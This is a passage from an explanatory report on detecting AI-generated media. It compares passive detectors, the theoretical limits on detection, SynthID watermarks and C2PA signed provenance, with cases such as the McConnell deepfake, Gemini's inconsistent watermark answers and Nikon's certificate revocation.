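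CuRe trains the network to estimate a proportion instead of choosing between two labels. Software blends a random photograph with a random fake, and the network estimates how much of the blend is fake, so the right answer for a blend that is 30% fake is 0.3. This is meant to make the network learn finer differences between real and fake images than choosing between two labels would.

A second stage is meant to remove the remaining shortcuts. The network represents each image as 1,024 numbers. CuRe keeps 128 combinations of these numbers that change a lot when a photograph is gradually turned into a fake, but little when one photograph is turned into another. The final classifier uses only these combinations. On AIGIBench, balanced accuracy was 80.2% with ordinary training, 89.8% after the first stage and 92.6% after both.

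### CuRe against Dual Data Alignment

The same paper tested CuRe and four existing detectors on increasingly compressed images. The table gives balanced accuracies on AIGIBench:

| JPEG quality | UFD | DRCT | GAPL | DDA | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.7% | 73.4% | 91.3% | 85.0% | 92.8% |
| 70 | 73.2% | 71.1% | 85.8% | 77.2% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 70.6% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 74.2% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.7% | 70.5% | 90.4% |

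CuRe lost 2.4 points between the highest and lowest quality, while DDA lost 14.5. CuRe also held up better under strong blur, scoring 90.4% to DDA's 70.0%. Across ten benchmarks, CuRe averaged 89.7% and DDA 84.5%, and CuRe came first on seven.

Each method's developers chose the test on which it looks robust. In Chen and colleagues' own test on GenImage, their detector, DDA, led the next-best by 9.3 points at JPEG quality 60. Scores can differ between papers even on the same test set. DDA scored 74.3% on Chameleon in its own paper and 82.9% in the CuRe paper.

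The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting network, because DDA uses DINOv2 and the main version of CuRe uses PE Core. When CuRe started from DINOv2, its AUC on AIGIBench was 0.835, well below DDA's 0.923. The two methods were also trained on different photographs, which may explain part of that gap, but CuRe's lead seems to depend heavily on PE Core. The natural test would be a version of DDA built on PE Core, which the paper doesn't include.

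### More generators, and newer ones

A detector trained on one generator can succeed by memorising that generator's fingerprint. When the training data covers thousands of generators, memorising every fingerprint is harder than learning something the generators share. This is the reasoning behind Community Forensics, a dataset of images from thousands of models that hobbyists and researchers have shared online. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* credits it with showing that detectors generalise better as the number and variety of their training generators increase. The Community Forensics detector also had the highest average of the 23 detectors that Ren and colleagues tested.

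Even a very broad training set goes out of date, so some developers retrain continually. BitMind, the company behind *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, runs a competition that rewards some participants for producing synthetic media and others for detecting it. The test material changes about every four hours, and the company periodically builds a new detector from the winning entries.

BitMind tested successive versions of its detector on the same set of media, from generators the oldest version had not been trained on. Between November and April 2026, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. When a real image was paired with a synthetic one, the share of pairs in which the detector rated the real image as more likely to be synthetic fell from 15.8% to 9.8%.

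The later versions may have trained on those same generators, so the result measures the value of fresh data more than the ability to handle unseen generators. BitMind was also testing its own product. Still, the gain is plausible, because fine-tuning on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* had already helped audio detectors a great deal, though it helped image detectors much less.

### The remedies combined

The NTIRE 2026 challenge shows what developers can achieve when they are allowed to use everything at once. Gushchin and colleagues supplied training images from 20 open generators, with 12 kinds of distortion. They reserved most of the best open models and all the commercial ones for the validation and test sets. These sets also added new distortions, bringing the totals to 42 generators and 36 kinds of distortion. They matched real and synthetic images in size and JPEG quality, and applied one to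 five random distortions in a row to half of the test images, both real and synthetic.

Of 511 registered participants, 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The table gives the average AUCs for six of the top nine:

| Rank | Team | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 2 | Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| 5 | vincentlc | 0.953 | 0.873 |
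| 6 | UESTC | 0.973 | 0.868 |
| 9 | Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.834 |

These results are far better than those of ready-made detectors. Even the best conventional one performed close to chance on the hardest images in *REALIS*, a benchmark by mostly the same team.

Shallow Real added the Community Forensics images to its training data and was almost perfect on clean images, although many came from commercial generators. However, it did worst of the nine on damaged images. The entrant vincentlc distorted every training image and did worse than Shallow Real on clean images but better on damaged ones. Training on varied generators and training on varied damage seem to solve separate problems, although the two entrants used different networks, so other explanations are possible. A very similar detector from Shallow Real's team won the face challenge, so the design alone doesn't determine how well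 a detector withstands damage.

The winners didn't face entirely unseen generators. MICV, a team from Ant Group, trained six large networks on millions of images, including some from GPT-Image, Seedream and Nano Banana Pro. The hidden test included generators closely related to each of these three. Ant International did just as well and lists only open generators among those it ran itself, but the public datasets it added may have contained images from commercial generators.

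An AUC of 0.972 also leaves many errors. If the scores of real and synthetic images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC catches about 65% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with about 95% at an AUC of 0.997. Accuracy at this level takes a lot of computing power. Ant International's detector has 14 billion parameters and handles 2.2 images a second on a high-end A100 processor, so a platform with ten million uploads a day would need more than 50 such processors running constantly.

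### A limit on every detector

Training can only teach a detector to use evidence that is in the file. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove that in the extreme case, where a generator produces every possible image exactly as often as it occurs among real ones, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class.

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far real and synthetic media are from that extreme. If P(x) is the probability of file x among real media and Q(x) its probability among synthetic media, then

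TV = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all possible files.

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no file could belong to both. Suppose that only three files are possible:

| File | Share of real media | Share of synthetic media |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

Here TV = ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. The best simple rule is to flag only file C, which gives a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 20%. The difference is 30 points, exactly the TV. Flagging B as well adds as much to the false positive rate as to recall, and flagging A adds more. The same reasoning applies to any number of files, so for every detector and threshold

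recall ≤ false positive rate + TV.

When the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, which is 35% in the example. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) sets out this limit for visual media.

The limit on AUC follows from a little geometry. In a plot of recall against the false positive rate, no detector's curve can rise above a line that starts at a height of TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area above that line is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. The area below it, and therefore the AUC, is at most

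AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived this bound for text and showed that in some cases a detector can reach it exactly. Nothing in the proof depends on the medium. For three values of TV, the limits are:

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Lowest error with equal classes | Highest recall at a 1% false positive rate |
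|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% | 21% |

A total variation distance of 0.5 between real and fake media still allows a respectable AUC, but no detector could catch much more than half of the fakes without many false alarms.

### What processing does to the limit

Applying the same processing to both classes can't increase TV. In the example, suppose compression turns files A and C into the same file. The merged file makes up 70% of both classes and B makes up 30% of both, so TV falls from 0.3 to 0 and no evidence is left to tell the classes apart. If compression merges A and B instead, the merged file makes up 80% of real media and 50% of synthetic media, and TV stays at 0.3.

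No detector for compressed files can outperform the best possible detector for originals, because anyone with an original file could compress it and then run the compressed-file detector. Those two steps together are a detector for originals.

This rule helps interpret cases where compression seemed to improve detection, as it did for AIDE. Compression can't have added evidence, so it must have offset a flaw in how the detector used the evidence it had. The rule doesn't cover tests that damage only one class, as Pirogov and Artemev's did, because the damage is then a new difference between real and fake. People can also alter a fake deliberately to evade detection, so results for ordinary processing don't reliably predict how a detector will perform against such changes.

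### Are current generators close to it?

Nobody can calculate TV for photographs directly, because there are far too many possible images. But the bound also works in reverse. A detector with a given AUC could not exist unless

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC)).

For the winner of the NTIRE challenge, this gives a TV of at least 0.93 on clean images and about 0.76 on damaged ones. The real and synthetic images in that test therefore remained very different after several rounds of damage. But TV counts every difference between the two collections, including any shortcuts the organisers failed to remove, so it could be lower for images in circulation.

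The experiments by Aczel and colleagues also suggest that the limit is some way off, despite their paper's title. They trained a small diffusion model on each of 19 datasets, then trained detectors to recognise its output. The strongest detector was almost perfect on most datasets, even with images of only 32 by 32 pixels. It struggled most with very simple pictures, such as handwritten digits, which the generator could learn almost perfectly. In a separate test on medical scans, all the detectors became very accurate as the image size rose to 128 by 128 pixels. These conditions were easy because each detector was tested on the generator it had trained on. But the theorem concerns the best possible detector, and easy conditions come closer to showing what that detector could do.

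*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) responds to the bound more directly, arguing that detection stays possible as long as there is a definite gap between the distributions of real and generated images. That is true, but the claim that the gap will last is a hypothesis, and better generators could shrink it. Cameras could shrink it too. Chen and colleagues noticed that some smartphone photographs contain traces like those in synthetic images, probably because the phones enhance pictures with AI. If more photographs come to resemble generated images, the TV distance will fall even if generators stop improving.

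### Several files from one source

The bound applies to one file at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) points out that an investigator often has many samples from the same source, such as all the posts from one account. Weak evidence from each sample can add up to strong evidence about the source.

Suppose a trace appears in 60% of synthetic images and 40% of real ones, so that TV is 0.2. With one image, the best possible detector is wrong 40% of the time. If an account has posted 25 images, all real or all synthetic, an investigator can check each one for the trace and judge them all synthetic if more than half have it. That verdict is wrong about 15% of the time. With 101 images, the error falls to about 2%.

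Chakraborty and colleagues show that the combined total variation distance (TV) of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The number needed for reliable detection grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single file, so halving that distance requires about four times as many samples.

The reply is sound for bot accounts, but it is little help to a newsroom with one disputed photograph. It also assumes that the samples are independent and share the same origin. An account may mix photographs with fakes, and if one app has processed all its pictures in the same way, a detector may make the same mistake on every one. Several frames of a video or seconds of a recording provide more evidence than one, but they are so similar that the gain is smaller than the formula predicts.

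### Lost evidence or poor training?

If one detector fails on a set of files and another succeeds, the files must contain enough evidence to tell real from synthetic. Failure by every known detector doesn't prove that the evidence is missing, because a better detector might still find it.

By this test, poor training explains many of the worst results. In the NTIRE challenge, Shallow Real's AUC was 0.162 lower on damaged images than on clean ones, but the winner scored 0.972 on the damaged images, so about 86% of Shallow Real's drop was avoidable. On Chameleon, where leading detectors had fallen towards chance, CuRe reached a balanced accuracy of 93.8%. BitMind reports an AUC of 0.915 on the images from *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, where the three open detectors had done little better than guessing.

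CuRe's results also suggest that compression leaves more usable evidence than earlier tests indicated. The detectors that Grommelt and colleagues retrained were only 55% accurate at JPEG quality 60, while CuRe stayed above 90% at quality 30, though on different images. Compression probably destroyed the evidence those older networks relied on but left coarser evidence that they hadn't learned to use.

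Degradation destroys some of the evidence detectors use. The two best teams in the NTIRE challenge trained heavily on damaged images, and their scores still fell from 0.997 to 0.972, so better training probably can't recover all of that loss.

For compressed speech, whether better training can close the gap seems to depend on the recordings. Training on neural codecs removed most of the errors that codecs caused on the FoR dataset, so most of the cues that distinguish real from fake speech had survived compression there. The same training hardly helped on In-the-Wild. The codecs may have erased the cues in those clips, or the right training may not exist yet.

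## Can watermarks do what detectors cannot?

Passive detectors depend on traces that generators leave by accident, while a watermark is a signal that the company running the generator adds deliberately. The company can therefore choose a signal that survives ordinary processing and keep using it when the generator changes.

The main example is SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the image version works. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026.

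### How a mark gets into a picture

A simple hand-designed watermark shows how software can read a change too small to see. Suppose a program raises or lowers the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by one level out of 255, following a secret pattern with equal numbers of ups and downs. To read the mark, another program multiplies each pixel's brightness by +1 if the pattern raised it or −1 if the pattern lowered it, then adds up the results. Each change adds 1 to the sum, for a total of 10,000. The picture's own variation is unrelated to the pattern, so it mostly cancels. If that variation is about 20 levels per pixel, it typically leaves about 20 × √10,000 = 2,000. The mark's total is five times this interference, although the change to each pixel is only a twentieth of the picture's own variation.

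The same scheme can carry a message if the program uses the pattern for a 1 and its reverse for a 0. If four bits share the same 10,000 pixels, each gets 2,500 pixels and produces a signal of 2,500 against interference of about 1,000, so the reader misreads each bit about 0.6% of the time. A longer message is therefore more fragile unless the mark is made more visible.

SynthID replaces the fixed pattern with two neural networks trained together. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a nearly identical one containing the mark. The decoder takes any image and gives a score for whether the mark is present. During training, both marked and unmarked images are randomly altered, for instance by cropping or compression, before they reach the decoder. Training reduces the decoder's mistakes while limiting how visibly the encoder changes an image, so the encoder learns to make marks that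 survive those alterations. The mark also depends on the image, which makes it harder to copy to another image.

SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, can also store a 136-bit message in a 512-by-512-pixel image. The message can show, for example, which company's generator made the image.

The SynthID encoder works on finished images, so Google can use it with any generator, including future ones. A SynthID reader checks for the same kind of mark whichever generator made the image. This largely removes the problem of unseen generators for companies that take part.

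### Reading a mark as a statistical test

Suppose a mark consists of 20 bits, and a watermark reader compares the bits it extracts from a file with the mark's bits. In an unmarked file, each extracted bit should match by chance half the time. Of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit strings, one matches perfectly, 20 have a single mismatch and 190 have two. If the reader requires at least 18 matches, 211 strings pass, so the false positive rate is about 0.02%.

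Degradation flips some of the bits in marked files. Assuming that it flips each bit independently, the results for different thresholds are:

| Matches required | Unmarked files flagged | Marked files recognised, 10% of bits flipped | Marked files recognised, 25% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0.0001% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.02% | 68% | 9% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 96% | 41% |
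| 14 of 20 | 5.8% | 99.8% | 79% |

A longer mark makes this choice easier. With 100 bits and 70 required matches, the false positive rate is about 0.004%, and the reader still detects about 90% of marked files when a quarter of their bits have flipped. In practice, a larger share of bits would flip than in a shorter mark, because each bit is stored in less of the picture.

The main advantage of watermarking over passive detection is that the operator can set the false positive rate in advance. A passive detector's false positives vary with cameras, apps and file formats, but a real photograph should match a secret string of bits only by chance, whatever camera took it. This matters most when fakes are rare. If 1% of files are marked and 10% of the watermark bits have flipped, about 97% of the files that the 18-match rule flags are marked. At the same base rate, only 42% of the files flagged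 by the passive detector with 71% recall and a 1% false positive rate were fake.

All of this assumes that unmarked files yield random bits, but Gowal and colleagues warn that they usually don't. A neural decoder may tend to produce certain bits for certain kinds of picture. If the bits of some unmarked pictures matched 60% of the time instead of 50%, the 18-match rule would wrongly flag 0.36% of them, 18 times as many as planned.

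Their solution is to measure false positives instead of calculating them. They run the decoder on a large set of images known to be unmarked and see how many score at least as high as the new file:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of unmarked images)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the file being tested, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A watermark reader that flags a file only when p is 0.1% or less will wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked files, as long as they resemble the images in the set. Distribution shift can still cause more false alarms. The operator can then expand the set with the kind of image that causes them, without retraining either network, or have the reader return "uncertain" when the evidence is weak.

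### How much processing a mark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O against several published watermarks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, using 30 kinds of alteration. They set each system's threshold to flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked images under the harshest alterations. The table shows the share of marked images that each system then recognised. WAM and VideoSeal come from Meta, and the table gives the midpoint where the paper reports a range:

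| Alterations at their harshest | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower image quality | 99.99% | 99.4% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Changes of geometry | 99.97% | 76.0% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Several alterations combined | 98.06% | 56.0% | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| All alterations | 99.72% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |

The quality group presumably includes compression, and all four systems handled it well. Most of the differences came from geometric changes, such as rotation, which move the mark away from where the decoder checks for it. StegaStamp had perfect scores, but human raters found that it left more visible flaws than any other system in the study.

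These results are far better than those of passive detectors. The winner of the NTIRE 2026 image challenge would catch about 65% of damaged fakes at a false positive rate of 1%, while SynthID-O recognised 99.72% of watermarked images at a rate of 0.1%. However, the tests used different images and damage, and the SynthID-O figure does not cover fakes without a watermark.

Google also tested its own system, SynthID-O, on alterations it had listed during development. The scores show how well the system handles damage its developers foresaw. Less familiar damage could be harder to handle, as it was for several passive detectors.

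The errors were also less evenly spread than in the 20-bit example. Under the harshest combinations, about 10.5% of SynthID-O's message bits flipped. If every image had lost about that many, almost all the 136-bit messages would still have matched far better than chance. But when Gowal and colleagues looked for the mark by counting matching bits, they found it in only about 92% of the images. Some images must have lost most of their message while others lost hardly any. When they used the decoder's separate score for the presence of a mark, they found it in 98%.

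Screenshots are harder to assess. They usually rescale a picture and often recompress it, which SynthID should withstand. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes a small trial in which Google's chatbot, Gemini, recognised a cropped image made with Google's model. OpenAI's checker recognised an original ChatGPT image but not a screenshot of it. The original also carried signed metadata, which a screenshot removes, so the checker may have relied on the metadata and missed the watermark both times.

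These figures don't cover deliberate attempts to remove a mark or to forge one on a real photograph. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make such attempts slow and expensive, partly by restricting access to the decoder. To defend against forgery, they suggest also comparing a marked image with stored descriptions of images the generator made.

### Marks in sound

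SynthID puts its audio mark into the frequency components of the sound, at a level people can't hear. The length of a recording limits how much of the mark a reader can use. Suppose a 20-bit mark repeats every two seconds and degradation flips a quarter of the bits. A two-second clip contains one copy, and a reader using the 18-match rule recognises it 9% of the time. In a ten-second clip, the reader can take a majority vote over five copies of each bit. This cuts the share of wrong bits from 25% to about 10% and raises the recognition rate to about 66%. OpenAI, which also uses SynthID for audio, says its checker may find nothing if a clip is too short.

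Repeating the mark also helps locate synthetic passages. Google's public checker reports which segments of a recording or video are marked, but for an image it reports only whether a mark is present.

Neural codecs are probably a greater threat to audio marks than MP3. The few tokens they send have room for little beyond what a listener needs, so an inaudible mark is likely to be lost. Developers could train a mark to survive particular codecs, as they train image marks to survive JPEG, but the mark would then use some of the very few bits available for the voice. OpenAI's guidance says that compression and format conversion can weaken a mark, but it gives no detection rates and doesn't mention neural codecs. The strong results for SynthID-O are for images and may not hold for a voice message sent through a neural codec.

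### Which generators add a mark

A watermark helps only if the generator adds one. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API on 19 May 2026 and extended it to audio on 31 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). InfoQ (2026) also lists Nvidia, the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs as SynthID adopters.

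At first, people needed a different tool for each company's marks. In eWeek's trial, Gemini didn't recognise an image from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's checker didn't recognise images from Gemini. In early October 2026, Google opened a single checker to the public. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the checker reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. ElevenLabs is missing from that list, a notable gap for anyone checking a cloned voice.

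Open models, which people can download and run on their own computers, will probably remain the largest gap in watermarking. SynthID adds its mark after the image is finished, and Gowal and colleagues count it as an advantage that a company can easily switch this step off. Anyone running an open model can also switch it off. Other methods build the mark into the generator, which makes it harder to leave out, but each such mark is tied to a particular model. Files made before a company adopted SynthID also lack the mark.

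A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose half the pictures that a newsroom checks are synthetic, 40% of those come from generators that add a mark, and the watermark reader detects 99% of the marks. Finding no mark then lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic only from 50% to 38%. If 80% came from such generators, the chance would fall to 17%. People who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark, so a missing mark is probably weaker evidence against a harmful fake than against synthetic pictures in general.

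Even so, a watermark reader makes its limits clearer than a passive detector, which often labels an unfamiliar fake as real. OpenAI's checker gives no verdict when it finds no mark, and Google's includes a warning that the absence of a mark doesn't rule out AI. Google also offers businesses a separate passive detector for images, which would be unnecessary if every generator added a mark.

### The picture of Mitch McConnell

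In early July 2026, Reddit and X users shared a picture that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. He had gone into hospital on 14 June and had seldom appeared in public since, so the picture seemed plausible. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes reported that it contained a SynthID watermark and was AI-generated. The watermark had survived screenshots and reposts, according to TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

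Headlines credited Google, but Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reports that the watermark pointed to OpenAI's tools. OpenAI had adopted SynthID only seven weeks earlier. Before that, its images carried signed metadata, which would probably not have survived the screenshots. The case is good evidence that a watermark can survive real circulation, but identifying the image depended on the hoaxer using a generator that had recently adopted SynthID.

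A watermark would have been much less useful when PolitiFact examined a photograph of McConnell, released by his own office, that people suspected was AI-generated. The absence of a watermark can't show that a picture is real, so fact-checkers have to look at where it came from and how its versions differ.

### When the chatbot gets it wrong

Until October 2026, most people had to ask Gemini whether an image contained Google's watermark. When Google introduced this check in November 2025, it said Gemini would also "use its own reasoning", according to Gizmodo. The answer could therefore be a watermark detection result, the output of Gemini's reasoning, or a mixture of the two.

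The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) shows the result. In January the homeland security secretary posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted the same scene with her crying. Journalists gave Gemini the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and the secretary's version. According to Gemini's responses, SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the first two, and the third seemed to be the original.

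A few hours later, the journalists asked again about the White House picture. Gemini called it an authentic photograph, didn't mention SynthID, and described Levy Armstrong as stoic. In a third test, it reported SynthID had found that the picture was not made with Google's AI. Google couldn't reproduce the first result and didn't explain the contradiction.

The second answer was clearly the chatbot's fault, because it described the wrong picture and cited no watermark check. The other two are harder to judge, because the public had no separate tool to read the watermark. But a fixed decoder should give an identical file the same score every time, so the contradiction more likely came from Gemini, or from a change Google made between the tests, than from a weak watermark. It doesn't cast doubt on the manipulation, which the White House didn't dispute.

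Six months later, fact-checkers at Lead Stories found a clearer fault. Schenk, in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, describes tests with a real photograph, a real video and AI versions of both. In each of four chats, the team uploaded one file, asked Gemini whether it had a SynthID mark, then uploaded a second file and asked again. Gemini gave the first file's result for the second file every time. It reported a real photograph uploaded after an AI image as marked, and an AI image uploaded after a real photograph as unmarked.

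Nothing was wrong with the watermarks themselves, and starting a new chat for each file avoided the problem. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and the team's tests appeared to confirm this. The same fault doesn't easily explain The Intercept's first test, in which Gemini gave different results for files in one chat.

### Real photographs with a mark

Google's public checker works without a chatbot, but its results can still be disputed. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

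The update suggests that at least part of the problem was in the detector. Google acknowledges in its guidance that the system can, very rarely, report a mark in a file that never had one. Rare errors add up because people make about a million verification requests a day across Google's products, as Rijo notes. If half of those requests concerned unmarked files and the false positive rate were 0.1%, the rate in Google's published test, there would be about 500 false alarms a day. Google hasn't given an error rate for the public checker, and five images are too few to estimate one.

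In such cases, the mark and the photograph may also both be genuine. An app may have used AI to sharpen a face or remove an object, perhaps without the person who posted the picture knowing. In an earlier case, Google told Full Fact that a mark meant an image had been "generated or modified with AI" and that it couldn't say how or to what degree. A news photograph with one retouched corner can therefore produce the same result as an image of a scene that never happened, and someone has to find the original to tell them apart.

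## Can signed records of origin do what detectors cannot?

Unlike a SynthID mark, a signed provenance record can show how someone edited a picture, as long as every program that handled the picture listed what it did. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and apps show the records to users as Content Credentials. According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, the coalition has hundreds of members, including Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

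C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses digital signatures to make tampering evident. People can still change a picture or its record, but anyone who checks the file afterwards can tell that something changed.

### One photograph from camera to social network

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera writes several statements, called assertions, which record details such as the camera model and the time. It also calculates a hash, a number that depends on every byte of the image. It then lists the hashes of the image and of all the assertions in a "claim", and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the camera stores inside the image file.

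A toy example shows how hashing and signing work together. Suppose the whole file is four numbers, 116, 116, 124 and 124, from the start of the row in the earlier JPEG example. For the hash, multiply each number by its position, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 33:

116 × 1 + 116 × 2 + 124 × 3 + 124 × 4 = 1,216, which leaves 28.

To sign the hash, 28, the camera raises it to the power of its secret key, 7, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. That remainder, 19, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 19 to the power of the public key, 3. The result, 6,859, leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 33, which matches the hash. This is a small version of RSA, a well-known signature scheme. Anyone could work out a secret key this small, but real keys are far too long for that.

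Compressing the row at JPEG quality 75 turned these four numbers into 114, 118, 122 and 126. Their hash is 32, so the signature no longer matches the file. Real hashes are much longer, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash.

The photographer now crops and brightens the picture in an editing program. This creates a new file that doesn't match the camera's hash. If the program supports C2PA, it writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the edits, includes the camera's manifest as an "ingredient", and signs the result with its own key. A reader can still confirm that the camera signed the first manifest. But without the original file, they can't recompute its hash, so they have to trust the program's account of the edits.

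Under version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, software that reads the file finds the latest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the signer's certificate is still valid. A certificate is a document that links a key to its owner, and the organisation that issued it can revoke it. The software then checks the assertions, the ingredients and finally the image itself.

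Anyone can make a key and sign a file with it, so the software must also check whether the signer is trusted. imgkey's unofficial guide, *C2PA overview*, explains that the specification leaves the choice of signers to a separate trust list.

Finally, the photographer posts the picture on a social network, which shrinks and recompresses it. If the network saves only the pixels, the manifest disappears and the copy looks like any unsigned picture. If it copies the old manifest into the new file, the hash doesn't match and the check fails, even though nobody has altered the scene. To keep the record valid, the network has to do what the editing program did and sign a new manifest that lists the resizing.

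A record may be lost even before the file reaches the network. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform was enough to remove the metadata.

### Finding a lost record

A copy without its manifest can still be traced to the record if someone has kept the record in a database. C2PA calls the image's hash a "hard binding" because it identifies one exact file. C2PA also allows "soft bindings", which survive moderate changes, as imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains. A soft binding can be a watermark that carries the record's identification number, or a fingerprint that software calculates from the picture's content without adding anything to the picture.

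A toy fingerprint has a 1 for each number above the row's average and a 0 for each number below it. The original row (116, 116, 124, 124) and the compressed row (114, 118, 122, 126) both give 0011, although their hashes differ. But a completely different row (20, 20, 200, 200) also gives 0011.

Longer fingerprints make such accidents rarer, but a search that tolerates more damage also finds more unrelated pictures. Suppose fingerprints have 64 bits and behave like random strings, and the database holds a billion records. A search that allows up to 5 bits to differ returns an unrelated picture about once in 2,200 searches, while one that allows up to 10 returns about ten unrelated pictures per search on average.

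Even a correct match doesn't show that the copy is unaltered. A forger who swaps one face in a crowd may leave the fingerprint intact, and the search will find the genuine photograph's record. A fact-checker still has to compare the two pictures, but the search provides the original.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since. The signer is usually a company. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft standard that builds on C2PA, explains that the signature comes from the vendor of the hardware or software and proposes a way for named people to add their own identity.

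A trusted time-stamp can also prove that a file existed by a certain date. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends a special manifest for this. Such a record would quickly expose an old war photograph presented as recent.

A signed record of origin does not prove that a photograph is truthful. A photographer can stage an event or write a false caption. They can also photograph a screen showing an AI-generated image, and the camera will sign an accurate record of taking that photograph.

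Generators can use the same standard to record that an image is synthetic, but anyone who wants to deceive can remove that record in seconds. Photographers usually want others to be able to check their pictures, so they have a reason to keep the record. To pass off a fake as a signed photograph, a deceiver would have to forge a record, which is much harder than deleting one. Signed records are therefore better suited to helping authenticate real media than to catching fakes.

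### How a Nikon camera signed a picture it hadn't taken

In 2025 Nikon added C2PA to its Z6III camera. Users requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. In early September a user named Adam Horshack showed how to make the camera sign someone else's picture, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes. He copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6III's memory card. When he used the multiple-exposure function to combine that file with a black image, the camera signed the result as its own photograph.

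Horshack never broke the cryptography. The camera's key worked as intended, but the software that decided what to sign had a gap.

Nikon suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces the company's notice, which confirmed "an issue" without describing it. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then told users that every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension was invalid. This invalidated the certificates of honest photographers as well as those of any forgers, presumably because Nikon couldn't tell from the signatures which pictures were genuine.

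Revocation also works only if the reader's software checks for it. In PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack explains that the available tools didn't check for revocation by default. When he turned the check on, his false pictures failed verification. Other verification sites still accepted them, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

The certificate status shown on the camera can also be out of date. Nikon warns in its manual that a camera that hasn't connected to the cloud service since its certificate was revoked will still display the certificate as valid. A photographer working offline could keep taking pictures without knowing that the signatures on them were worthless.

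Passive detectors also make mistakes, but a detector that wrongly passes one fake may catch the next, whereas a flawed signing camera can give any number of fakes a valid signature. Readers have no reason to doubt those fakes until someone discovers the flaw. The camera's maker can then withdraw trust from all of them at once, which nobody can do with a detector's past verdicts.

### Do platforms keep and show the records?

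Most viewers will never check a file's signed record themselves, so they depend on platforms to read it and display a label. In its first audit, Indicator published 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content.

Indicator's later audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label synthetic content. The platforms labelled them inconsistently, and even the two best, LinkedIn and Pinterest, labelled only some of them.

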